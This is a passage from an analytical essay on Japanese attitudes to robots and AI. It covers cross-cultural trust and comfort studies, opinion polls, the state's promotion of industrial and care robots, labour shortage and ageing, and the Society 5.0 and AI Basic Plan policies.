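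The third experiment used Pepper, a humanoid robot that works in shops and hotels. Americans were more comfortable with it when the description said it lacked emotional abilities (6.78) than when the description said it had them (5.86). Japanese participants were more comfortable when the description said it had them (5.64 against 5.02), but both of their averages were below both American ones.

The Japanese were also more inclined to say that robots have a soul, with an average of 2.93 on an 11-point scale against 0.71 for the Americans. Castelo and Sarvary link this to animism and suggest that it explains why the Japanese are more comfortable with humanlike machines. Animism may be part of the explanation, but 2.93 is well below the middle of the scale, and among the Japanese who read about the emotional Pepper, the correlation between belief in robot minds and comfort was only 0.25.

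The clearest difference between Japan and the United States comes from a study of how people treat AI when money is at stake. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan in 2021 with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Some played a trust game. The first player can stop at once, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and their points were converted into real money.

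Of the Americans whose partner had trusted them, 75 per cent shared the gains with a human but only 34 per cent with an AI. Among Japanese participants, the figures were 66 and 56 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with humans (41 per cent) and AI (42 per cent), while Americans cooperated less often with AI (36 per cent) than with humans (49 per cent).

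Japanese people seem to exploit machines less than Americans do. Karpus and colleagues go further and say that such exploitation is absent in Japan. This is a little too strong, since their Japanese players treated the AI somewhat worse than humans in the trust game, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest gap. Japanese players who took advantage of an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

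People who are more considerate towards a machine do not necessarily trust it more. In the trust game, 70 per cent of the Japanese second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83 per cent of the Americans.

### How large the differences are

A statistical test shows whether a difference between two groups is likely to be due to chance, but not how large it is. To measure its size, researchers often divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around their group's average. The result, usually called *d*, allows comparison of differences measured on different scales.

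The scores for dealing with robots in the 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues make a simple example. The 135 Japanese averaged 1.754 with a standard deviation of 0.736, and the 59 Americans averaged 1.489 with a standard deviation of 0.478. The pooled standard deviation weights each group by its size:

√[(134 × 0.736² + 58 × 0.478²) ÷ 192] ≈ 0.669

d = (1.754 − 1.489) ÷ 0.669 ≈ 0.40

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the share of the two curves that overlaps is 2Φ(−d/2), or about 84 per cent here, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. A randomly chosen Japanese participant would be more negative than a randomly chosen American one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The bell curve is only an approximation, because many scores lie close to the bottom of the scale. The gap was not statistically significant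 once the researchers had allowed for the number of countries they were comparing.

The same calculation, using the averages or test statistics in the other papers, gives these approximate figures:

| Measure | Source | Higher group | d | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worry about robots' effect on society | Bartneck and colleagues, 2005 | Japanese (v. Dutch) | 0.71 | 72% |
| Negative attitude to dealing with robots | Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | Japanese (v. Americans) | 0.40 | 84% |
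| Preference for robots relative to people, men only | MacDorman and colleagues | Japanese (v. Americans) | 0.37 | 85% |
| Liking for an android before meeting it | Haring and colleagues | Australians (v. Japanese) | 0.66 | 74% |
| Money entrusted to an android | Haring and colleagues | Australians (v. Japanese) | 0.76 | 70% |
| Sense of safety before meeting an android | Haring and colleagues | Japanese (v. Australians) | 0.57 | 77% |
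| Belief that robots have a soul | Castelo and Sarvary | Japanese (v. Americans) | 1.03 | 61% |
| Guilt at exploiting an AI | Karpus and colleagues | Japanese (v. Americans) | 1.16 | 56% |

The two largest gaps are in whether people treat a machine as something like a person. The gaps in liking, trust and worry are smaller, and most of them contradict the stereotype. These results give some support to the premise of the argument from animism, that the Japanese more readily see a mind in a machine, but not to its conclusion that they therefore like and trust machines more.

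### Why the studies conflict

Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) write in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* that there has been "a great deal of confusion" in this literature. Part of the problem is that none of these samples represents a country, since the participants were students, academics, Aibo fans or people who do small paid tasks online. The Australians who met Actroid-F were more extraverted than the Japanese and on average six years older. Extraversion matters in that experiment because the more extraverted Japanese participants gave the robot more money.

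Language is another source of error. Castelo and Sarvary questioned their first Japanese group in English, which limited it to people who read English well, and switched to Japanese for later groups. Americans were more comfortable than Japanese participants with a picture of Kuri in the first experiment, but the two groups were about equally comfortable with the same picture in the second. Even a careful translation can affect the results, because Japanese has several words close to "soul" and "mind", such as *tamashii* and *kokoro*, and the choice between them may change how many people say a robot has one.

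People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. In the second experiment, the Japanese averages ranged from 5.19 to 7.42 and the American ones from 3.34 to 8.35. Japanese participants were less disturbed by the android but also less comfortable with the human. If they tended to avoid the ends of the scale, this pattern would appear even if the two publics felt much the same about androids.

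The type of robot also matters, because people use the word for very different things. Several of the Osaka academics told MacDorman's team that they had been thinking of the programmable equipment in their laboratories. A person may feel differently about a mechanical arm, a toy dog and a lifelike android. Even where both showed androids, Bartneck's face pictures and Castelo and Sarvary's home assistants may well have prompted different worries.

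*Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, supports the stereotype. Its online survey found that people in Britain felt more negative about humanoid robots than people in Japan did. But Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies, which concluded that people in Japan and South Korea encounter robots more often and rate them less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France.

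### Opinion on AI: worry, enthusiasm and rules

There are national polls on AI, which are better evidence about a whole public than experiments with students. The polls measure different attitudes that are easy to confuse. Someone who worries little about AI may not be excited by it, and may still want strict rules.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In Japan, Pew interviewed a representative sample of adults by telephone in early 2025. The survey asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

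| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |

In a survey of 25 countries, people in Japan were much less worried about AI than Americans were, and people in only five countries were less worried than the Japanese. But Japanese enthusiasm was at the median, and more than half of the Japanese chose the middle answer. Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the low level of worry, since 53 per cent of the Japanese had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the countries.

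The comparison with Germany is the most useful one for explaining policy. Germans gave almost the same answers as the Japanese, but they live under the EU's AI law, which has large fines and is among the strictest in the world. A relaxed public is therefore not enough to explain Japan's light rules. Americans have since moved further from the Japanese answers. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

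Other pollsters have found people in Japan pessimistic about what AI will do for them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's March 2026 article *AI Pessimism in Japan* analyses a 2024 Ipsos survey of about 1,000 people in Japan and over 23,000 in 32 countries. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society, though they had been even more pessimistic in 2022. Their answers resembled those in several Western countries and were far less hopeful than those in China.

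The Pew and Ipsos results are compatible. Someone who expects little from AI, good or bad, will tell one pollster that they are not very worried and another that it will not improve their life. The foundation's article attributes the pessimism to poor economic prospects, low trust in government and business, and lack of experience with AI. Many people likewise distrusted My Number, the national identity card, because they distrusted the government promoting it. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on correlations, and the article acknowledges that pessimism could also be the reason people do not try AI.

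Support for regulating AI in Japan looks stronger than worry about it. In an April 2023 poll by the news agency Kyodo, nearly 70 per cent of respondents wanted the development of AI to be regulated. The poll is old, taken in the months after ChatGPT made AI widely known, and without the same question in other countries it cannot show whether people in Japan want rules more than others do. But it is evidence against the idea that the government kept its rules light because the public wanted that.

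The Japanese government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists public concern about AI among the reasons for the AI Promotion Act. Pew's figures are consistent with this, since 83 per cent of Japanese respondents were either mainly concerned about AI or as concerned as they were excited.

### How many people use it

Japan's low use of AI does not fit well with the idea that its public is especially friendly to AI. In late 2025 the government relied on figures that put the share of people who had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) at 26.7 per cent in Japan, 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China. The software company ManageEngine (2025) quotes these figures on its blog from a Jiji Press report of 6 December 2025, but does not give the date or method of the survey. The figures were at least a year old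 by the end of 2026, and use of generative AI changes quickly.

Surveys of other groups also show low AI use in Japan. About 19 per cent of employees in Japan used AI at work, according to an OECD report that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites. This was the lowest share among the countries with comparable data, and the others ranged from 30 to 55 per cent. In 2023 only 36 per cent of Japanese 18-year-olds had used generative AI.

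Many people in Japan who do not use generative AI have not yet found a reason to, so low use does not prove that they fear it. When MIC, the communications ministry, asked non-users why they did not use it, over 40 per cent said they did not know how, and 40 per cent said they had no need of it. The government wants use to rise quickly, and the draft of its first AI Basic Plan aimed to raise the share of people using AI to 50 per cent, and eventually to 80.

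## Labour shortage and the state's promotion of robots

Japan adopted industrial robots earlier and in larger numbers than any other country, although its people do not seem unusually fond of machines. The main alternative to the cultural explanation is a shortage of workers, which Japan has experienced twice. In the 1960s, when the population was still young, factories grew faster than the supply of recruits. Since the mid-1990s, the working-age population has been shrinking. The state promoted robots during both shortages, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of scarce labour from the effect of an ageing population.

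### The first factory robots

Kawasaki Heavy Industries built Japan's first domestically produced industrial robot in 1969, under licence from the American company Unimation. Its ability to switch between operations interested industries with serious labour shortages, according to Kawasaki Robotics, the company's robot business. The robot cost 12 million yen, or about 33 years of starting pay for a university graduate, who then earned about 30,000 yen a month.

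Rising wages closed much of the gap between labour costs and robot prices within ten years. GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a set of case studies by the auditors of the US Congress, reproduces Japanese figures for average labour costs and robot prices. A playback robot repeats a sequence of movements stored in its memory.

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour cost per worker per year (million yen) | 0.99 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
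| Average robot price (million yen) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Playback robot price (million yen) | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Playback robot price in worker-years | 12 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

By 1978 a playback robot that replaced one worker on each of two shifts would have paid for itself in about two years, not counting installation and maintenance. Large firms also met little resistance from workers. Unions covered a whole company rather than a single trade, and workers received part of any savings as bonuses.

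The industry developed with little or no state help until the late 1970s. At first, MITI, as METI was then called, mostly helped the industry to organise. In 1971 interested companies formed a discussion group, which became the Japan Industrial Robot Association in 1972. The association surveyed markets, publicised robots and developed new uses for them. MITI usually encouraged growing industries to form such associations so that it would not have to deal with each firm separately. The association also defined robots very broadly, counting hand-operated manipulators and fixed-sequence machines, which other countries often left out. As a result, early comparisons overstated Japan's lead.

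In 1971 the Diet passed a law to promote electronics and machinery, which made robot makers eligible for tax breaks and financial help. A project to develop a factory without workers also began, but its backers soon abandoned it as too ambitious. A second law, passed in 1978, gave MITI a framework for spreading robots among small and medium-sized firms, which had less capital than large companies and more trouble finding workers.

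### How a small firm leased a robot

MITI took its model from the computer industry. IBM leased its computers, and in the early 1960s Japanese makers could not afford to do the same. MITI proposed a leasing company owned jointly by the state and the makers. The makers and the Ministry of Finance objected to the state holding shares, so the makers owned the company and the state-run Japan Development Bank lent it money.

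The Japan Robot Leasing Company (JAROL) opened in April 1980 on the same pattern. Twenty-four robot makers and ten insurance companies put up 100 million yen. Many of the makers did not want to join, and talks lasted about a year. A representative of one maker told GAO that they felt they had to join because the government was behind it. This was administrative guidance, in which a ministry makes requests that firms usually follow though no law obliges them to.

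A small firm that could not find enough welders, for example, could get a robot in four steps:

1. The firm chose a robot made by one of JAROL's members, since JAROL leased no others. JAROL was also trying to provide engineers to advise small customers.
2. JAROL borrowed the money. About 60 per cent of its operating funds came from the Development Bank at low interest, and the rest from commercial and long-term credit banks.
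3. JAROL bought the robot and paid the maker in full as soon as the lease was arranged.
4. The firm paid for the robot over about five years. The average lease was worth 21.9 million yen, or roughly 365,000 yen a month before interest and fees. One and a half workers cost about as much in 1978.

The robot maker was paid at once, bore no risk that a small customer would default, and reached buyers whom private leasing companies often turned away. MITI got robots into small firms, which its officials estimated took 90 per cent of the leases, without owning anything or giving grants. The Development Bank could lend to a single company with large shareholders instead of judging the credit of dozens of workshops. It also released each loan in full, whereas an ordinary bank might hold back 10 to 20 per cent as a deposit.

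For small firms that preferred to buy, two public lenders offered ten-year loans from 1980 for robots that took over dirty or dangerous work, with a budget of 5.8 billion yen in the first year. The robot association helped decide which machines qualified. Manufacturers that installed computerised robots could also deduct an extra 13 per cent of the price from their taxable profits in the first year. By one estimate, this and other allowances let a firm write off up to 52.5 per cent of a robot's cost in that year.

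JAROL arranged leases worth 1.143 billion yen in its first full year, more than twice what it had expected. But Japanese makers shipped robots worth 78.4 billion yen in 1980, so the leases came to about 1.5 per cent of the market. Electrical machinery and car companies bought two-thirds of the robots, and most of these companies could pay without help. MITI officials told GAO that it was too early to judge the schemes and that small firms could not or would not buy robots without them. Some industry representatives agreed that the help was useful but said the industry would have kept growing without it. That seems right, because robot production had been rising quickly since 1976, before any of these incentives existed.

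### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's record was more mixed when it chose a technology itself. In the 1960s and 1970s it backed a national airliner, the YS-11, which flew well but failed commercially. The parts makers had little incentive to cut costs, because a separate joint venture with the state was responsible for the aircraft. MITI concluded that companies should handle production and sales, while the state helped with research. A project on memory chips from 1976 to 1979 followed this approach and succeeded. The state supplied nearly 30 billion yen of the project's 72 billion yen budget, as loans that the companies would repay if the research made a profit.

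In these earlier projects Japan was trying to catch up with American companies, but the Fifth Generation computer project, which MITI launched in 1982, aimed to overtake them. Its planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. The software would run on special hardware with many processors working at the same time. Engineers on loan from the large electronics companies did much of the work at a central institute in Tokyo.

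The project lasted ten years and cost more than 50 billion yen. Its engineers built working parallel machines that ran logic programs very fast, and it trained many researchers. But it did not produce computers that could converse or reason broadly, and companies found little use for its hardware. Ordinary computers had become cheap and fast enough to run similar programs, and most programmers never adopted logic programming. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

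MITI had committed itself to one technical approach for a decade, while the rest of the industry adopted another. It seems to have learned from this, since its next large computing programme, Real World Computing, funded several approaches, including neural networks, the technique behind today's AI.

### The New Robot Strategy

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government produced the largest plan to follow the ministry's turn towards robots for homes and care. In June 2014 Abe said he wanted to treble Japan's robot market to $22 billion by 2020, according to Robohub's *Japan's new robotics push* (2014). That autumn his government set up a council to write a five-year plan. The government published the New Robot Strategy early in 2015, shortly before the broader vision of Society 5.0.

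Under the strategy, the government aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots when providing elderly care from 60 to 80 per cent, and to reduce back injuries among care workers by having robots help to lift people. The first target is relevant to the argument about culture, because most people were already willing to use care robots but the government thought it still had to persuade many others.

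The state supported both makers and buyers of care robots. Two ministries subsidised the development of robots for selected care tasks from 2013, and from 2015 prefectures could use central government funds to help nursing homes buy them. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) report in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* that prefectures typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. The subsidy therefore covered half the price only for devices costing 200,000 yen or less, which favoured bed sensors over lifting machines. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered a subsidy.

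### An ageing population

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked at about 87 million in 1995 and had fallen to about 74 million by October 2024. The fertility rate in 2024 was 1.15 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. People aged 65 or over made up 29.3 per cent of the population.

The health ministry expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care employers already advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as the average employer. One reason is low pay. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The government sets the prices that care homes may charge, which limits how far they can raise wages.

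Robot numbers have not grown in step with these pressures. In 2023 Japan had 419 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Germany's ratio was slightly higher, and South Korea's was more than twice as high.

### Does ageing lead to more robots?

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, give the best-known evidence that it does. They start from the idea that people aged 21 to 55 do most manual factory work. When these workers become scarce, their wages rise. A firm then automates a task if

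W ÷ A > P

where W is the wage, A is a worker's productivity relative to a machine's, and P is the price of renting the machine. Ageing raises W, so firms find it worth automating more tasks.

They tested this on 60 countries, comparing ageing with the yearly increase in robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to those aged 21 to 55. They included future ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to consider its future workforce. Workers may move to or from countries that automate, which could distort the comparison, so they also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984 and found similar results.

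Their main estimate is that a rise of 0.2 in the ratio, roughly the difference in ageing between Germany and the United States, goes with about 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over the whole period this adds up to about three robots per thousand workers, or half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption among the 60 countries.

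Acemoglu and Restrepo left Japan out of their analysis because the International Federation of Robotics changed what it counted as a robot there in 2000, which made the Japanese figures impossible to compare over time. They still name Japan among the places where ageing encouraged automation.

Other data allow a rough check. In Germany the ratio was due to rise by 0.51, which on their estimate corresponds to nearly eight extra robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014. Japan has aged about as fast, but Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) found in *Robots and Employment* that its number of robots per worker grew quickly in the 1980s and then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to a shrinking manufacturing sector and weak investment, as firms let old robots wear out. Japan's experience does not fit the prediction well, although ageing may have prevented a steeper fall, and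 Japan had so many robots by 1990 that it had less room to add more.

### Robots and jobs

Adachi and colleagues studied robot prices from 1978 to 2017 using the Japanese industry association's annual survey of makers, which records the number and value of robots sold to each industry for each kind of task. Welding robots became much cheaper, while assembly robots fell less in price. Carmakers mostly bought welding robots and electronics firms mostly bought assembly robots, so the two industries faced different price changes. Comparing 13 industry groups, they found that a 1 per cent fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54 per cent and employment by 0.44 per cent.

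Cheaper robots replaced workers in some tasks, but they also reduced costs, and the industries that used them sold more and hired more. Heavy demand from car and electronics firms could have affected robot prices, so the economists repeated the analysis without these industries and found much the same result. They also compared local labour markets and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment in Japan by 2.2 per cent, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo had found a fall of 1.6 per cent in the United States.

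These results cast some doubt on robots as a remedy for labour shortage. Firms that install robots may be short of workers, but if they then expand, they need more people than before, and in a shrinking workforce they have to hire them from other employers. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found a similar pattern in individual companies, with firms that adopted robots having more employees one to three years later. It also found that firms eligible for a Japanese tax credit on new equipment bought more robots, so tax incentives can increase robot use, even if the leasing scheme of 1980 was too small to have changed much.

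### Care homes

Ageing should matter most in nursing homes, because old age creates the need for care and that care cannot be moved abroad. Eggleston and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 857 homes, of which 26 per cent used at least one robot. They counted any device that senses information, makes a decision and acts on it. The most common kind, in about 15 per cent of homes, was a monitoring system that alerts staff when someone gets out of bed or falls. Fewer than 8 per cent had a robot that helped to lift people.

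Homes that buy robots may be better run, so simply comparing homes with and without them could mislead. The economists therefore estimated the robots' effect using the number of robots per home that each prefecture planned to subsidise, which ranged from none to 1.16. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, so differences in staffing that follow the subsidies are probably due to the robots. By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and of nurses by 39 per cent, and made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

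All of the increase in staff was among temporary and part-time workers. The survey did not record hours, so some homes may have filled one full-time post with two part-timers. The simple comparison showed only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots. The much larger estimate depends on the assumption that prefectures' subsidy plans had no link to hiring except through robots.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study of the same sector by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over time and found that those using robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers. Staff also spent more of their time on tasks that need human contact. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

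Wright (2023), in *Robots Won't Save Japan*, is much less hopeful. He spent seven months in a Japanese care home, watching the staff work first without robots and then as the home introduced three: Hug, which lifts people, the robot seal Paro, and the humanoid Pepper. The staff had good reason to want help, since 86 per cent complained of back pain and some residents needed lifting eight times a day. But the robots gave them more work, because someone had to look after them as well as the residents. The robots also took over some of the contact with residents that staff found most rewarding. The director decided that none saved enough labour, and the home returned them. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright calls these "failed attempts" to bring robots into the home.

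Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* (2026) describes a similar problem first-hand. Pepper led an exercise class in a Japanese care home while an employee beside it performed the same movements.

Both accounts can be right, because Wright observed a single home with three robots of the kind that appear in publicity, whereas the survey mostly measured bed sensors. Sensors save staff from checking every room at night, while a humanoid robot needs an attendant. The survey is also biased in favour of robots, because a home that had tried them and sent them back would probably have reported having none.

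### How much ageing can account for

Japan became the leading user of robots largely because it had fast growth, rising wages, large car and electronics industries, and employers who could install robots without dismissing their core workers. Growth also caused a labour shortage, which was part of the reason. Ageing explains almost nothing about how Japan took the lead. In 1970 only about 7 per cent of its people were 65 or over, a smaller share than in most of Western Europe.

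Since the 1990s, ageing has had a clearer effect on government statements and subsidies than on robot installation in factories. It is the main reason for the care-robot programme, though three-quarters of care homes had no robot in 2017, when subsidies already covered most homes. International evidence suggests that ageing accounts for about a third of the differences between countries in factory robot installation, but Japan fits this pattern less well than most. The government could also have met the shortage of care workers by paying them more or admitting more from abroad. It did widen the visa routes for foreign care workers in 2019.

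The state regulated robots despite the shortage of workers. In 1981 a robot killed a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant, and in 1983, while MITI was still subsidising robots, the labour ministry required employers to fence them off from workers, under a statute that carries criminal penalties. Officials in the early 1980s promoted robots with cheap loans, leases and tax breaks, but used binding rules for safety. Deregulation became a central part of the government's plan for robots only in 2014, under Abe.

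## Society 5.0 and the case for AI as an economic remedy

Within a year of its 2015 robot strategy, Abe's government had extended the same reasoning to the whole economy and called the result Society 5.0. Officials now seldom use the name, but they still argue that data, AI and robots can restore growth and make up for a shrinking population.

### Five stages of society

The name Society 5.0 comes from the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in January 2016. The government has written such a plan every five years under a 1995 law that members of several parties put through the Diet. According to a history by the science ministry, MEXT (2026), the first three plans mainly covered research and its priority fields, and the fourth added innovation. The fifth also described the society that the research was meant to create.

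The planners divided history into five stages, beginning with hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information society. The Cabinet Office's web page *Society 5.0* describes the fifth as a human-centred society that combines economic growth with solving social problems by closely joining cyberspace and physical space.

Physical space is the ordinary world of roads, factories and bodies, and cyberspace is the computers and networks that hold data about it. Joining the two means running a cycle in which sensors collect data in physical space and networks carry it to large computers, such as the supercomputers in MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023). AI analyses the data and sends back an instruction to a machine or advice to a person, and the sensors then record what has changed. For example, sensors might measure a road bridge's vibration, a model would estimate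 when a part will fail, and an engineer would replace it before then. In an information society, people had to find and interpret the data themselves.

By 2021 officials wanted a "digital twin", a computer model that stays up to date with the real thing, for every element of society.

The growth half of the double aim had a numerical target. In *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target STI Policies for Moving Toward Society 5.0*, Harayama (2016), a member of the council that drafted the plan, presented the idea to foreign journalists as a way to reach Abe's goal of a 600 trillion yen economy by about 2020. Japan's GDP was still 592 trillion yen in 2023 and passed 600 trillion only in 2024, after a burst of inflation. Because the target was not adjusted for inflation, reaching it late is little evidence of whether Society 5.0 worked.

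The social half covered ageing, rural decline, energy, natural disasters and worn-out public works. The Japan Economic Foundation estimated that replacing old roads, bridges and water pipes would cost 190 trillion yen over the 50 years from 2011. Other countries will face many of these problems later, so the planners hoped to solve them in Japan first and then export the solutions. The Cabinet Office's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) described turning the falling birth rate and ageing population into strengths.

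The practical plan was more modest. The planners picked 11 systems, each in its own field, to develop and then connect through a common platform with shared data formats. Transport, energy and manufacturing came first. The others included community care, farming, disaster response, infrastructure maintenance and hospitality. The planners also promised deregulation so that companies could offer the new services.

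### Industrie 4.0 and the business federation

The number 5.0 was partly a response to Industrie 4.0, which German industry and government launched in 2011. The German name refers to a fourth industrial revolution, based on networked production, after those of steam, electricity and electronics. The programme's central idea is a factory in which machines, parts and orders exchange data, so that a production line can adjust itself to each order. The Japanese planners cited it, along with American and Chinese programmes, as an example of countries applying information technology mainly to manufacturing, and they wanted to apply it to everything else as well. According to an article from the electronics company Hitachi, the word "society" was chosen because society is the foundation of human life.

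The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Manufacturing was one of the three systems that Japan put first, and Germany's labour ministry opened a separate debate about the future of work in 2015. The clearer difference is that German companies set out to defend a strong position in machinery, whereas Japanese planners started from a list of national problems, including Japan's falling rank in research.

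Business leaders helped develop the idea of Society 5.0 and did much to spread it. Senior executives of Toyota and Hitachi sat on the council that drafted the plan. Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, published its own proposals in April 2016 and named five "walls" blocking Society 5.0: divided ministries, existing laws, gaps in technology, a shortage of skills, and public acceptance. In 2017 it rewrote its charter of good corporate behaviour around Society 5.0 and the United Nations' development goals. In 2018, under a chairman from Hitachi, it redefined Society 5.0 as a society that combines digital technology with people's imagination and creativity.

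Two of Keidanren's walls are relevant to the argument about culture. The federation counted the law as an obstacle from the beginning, so companies as well as officials were asking for lighter rules. It also thought public acceptance still had to be won, which is surprising if Japan is as at ease with machines as it is supposed to be.

### The Inobe family's robot

The best-known robot in a Japanese policy document appears in Innovation 25, which predates Society 5.0. Abe's government published this plan for what Japan should look like in 2025 in 2007, during his first term. The minister in charge was Sanae Takaichi, who as prime minister in 2026 oversaw the second AI Basic Plan.

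Innovation 25 tells the story of a day in the life of the Inobes, a family whose name is a pun on the Japanese pronunciation of "innovation". The household is a married couple, their son and daughter, the husband's parents and a robot called Inobē-kun (Japanese speakers often add "-kun" to boys' names). An accompanying list of 20 inventions for 2025 included a robot in every home, earphones that let the wearer talk with people from any country, and travel anywhere in the world without a wallet.

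Robertson, the anthropologist who compared such plans to wartime propaganda, focused on the family in this house. The planners had placed new technology in a traditional household of three generations, although fewer than one household in ten was still like this. In her reading, the robot is meant to encourage women to marry and have more children by taking over housework and care that men would otherwise have to share or foreign workers would have to do.

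Most of the evidence suggests that the image of the family robot served as advertising and did not shape policy. METI was already promoting partner robots before anyone invented the Inobes. None of the 11 systems in the Fifth Plan is a household robot, and the plan presents people living alongside robots and AI as an example of what a future society might offer. When the state paid for robots in care, nursing homes mostly bought bed sensors. By the real 2025, people in much of the world could buy translating earphones and pay by phone, but most homes with a robot had only a robot vacuum cleaner.

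Research funding is the main exception. Under the Moonshot programme, which the Cabinet Office lists among its policies for realising Society 5.0, the government pays for long-term research towards fixed goals. One goal is to develop, by 2050, robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. An interim target for 2030 is a robot that more than 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with in certain situations, which implies that people are not comfortable yet. In setting these goals, officials turned something very like Inobē-kun into a research target.

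### From Society 5.0 to AI ethics

In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a council of academics, executives and lawyers had drafted. The principles treat Society 5.0 as the goal and AI as a key technology for reaching it, and address how Japan could become an "AI-ready society", meaning one able to use AI well. They are based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

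Seven principles follow:

1. AI should respect human rights and extend people's abilities.
2. Everyone should have the education to understand and use it.
3. Personal data needs protection.
4. Society should weigh AI's benefits against its security risks.
5. No country or company should use a dominant position in AI to compete unfairly.
6. AI decisions should be fair, transparent and open to explanation.
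7. Government, universities and companies should work together on innovation.

Most lists of AI principles at the time set out how developers should behave. The Japanese council also addressed schools, users and the state, because it was describing a society. That is why its list has a seventh principle, which includes a duty on the government to reform regulations that obstruct the use of AI. Calling for deregulation is unusual in an ethical code, and it makes sense mainly if one accepts the premise of Society 5.0 that spreading the technology is itself good for people.

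The principles have lasted. METI and MIC based their 2024 guidelines for business on the three values. In both AI Basic Plans, the cabinet cites the 2019 document under the first guiding principle, which is to promote innovation while reducing risks.

### What became of the label

The government kept Society 5.0 in its Sixth Plan in 2021 but redefined it around security, resilience and individual well-being. In the Cabinet Office's summary of the plan, officials admitted that digitalisation had become an end in itself and had mostly sped up existing work.

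The government then used the label less. Its annual innovation strategy for 2025 still had an annex under the heading of realising Society 5.0, the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0の実現に向けた科学技術・イノベーション政策*. The cabinet adopted the Seventh Plan in March 2026, and the Cabinet Office said in half a sentence that officials had described the society Japan should aim for while keeping "the previous Society 5.0" in mind. The Cabinet Office's four-page summary of the plan leaves the phrase out. The next annual strategy, in draft as the Cabinet Office's *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), opens instead with a "revival of science" that will turn research into national power.

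Industry was slower to drop Society 5.0. In *産業競争力強化と Society 5.0 の実現に向けて* (2025), the electronics industry association JEITA asked for a Seventh Plan built around the idea. JEITA (2026) still called digital technology the key to Society 5.0 and to easing the effects of ageing.

The vision gave way to something closer to ordinary industrial policy with a security element. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026), the Seventh Plan was the first to promote research with both military and civilian uses. Its target for public and private research spending is 180 trillion yen over five years, up from 120 trillion. The old target was out of reach, since spending in the first four years came to 86.3 trillion. AI and advanced robots come first on a list of six "national strategic technologies", for which companies will get a larger tax credit. The planners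 also named late digital transformation as one cause of Japan's decline in research and industry, ten years after the government had set out to lead the world in it.

### The economic case in the AI Basic Plans

The two AI Basic Plans now set out the case for AI, and their opening chapters do not use the phrase Society 5.0. The first plan repeated the familiar diagnosis of stagnation and labour shortage, and added that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in AI investment.

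The cabinet's remedy starts with getting Japan to use AI. The Cabinet Office argued that basic research and practical application are so close in AI that a country that does not use the technology will not learn to build it. If Japanese hospitals, farms and factories use AI, they will produce data and show developers what is missing. Developers can then build Japanese systems for those tasks and sell them abroad. To set an example, the government has given 180,000 of its employees access to a generative AI service called GENAI.

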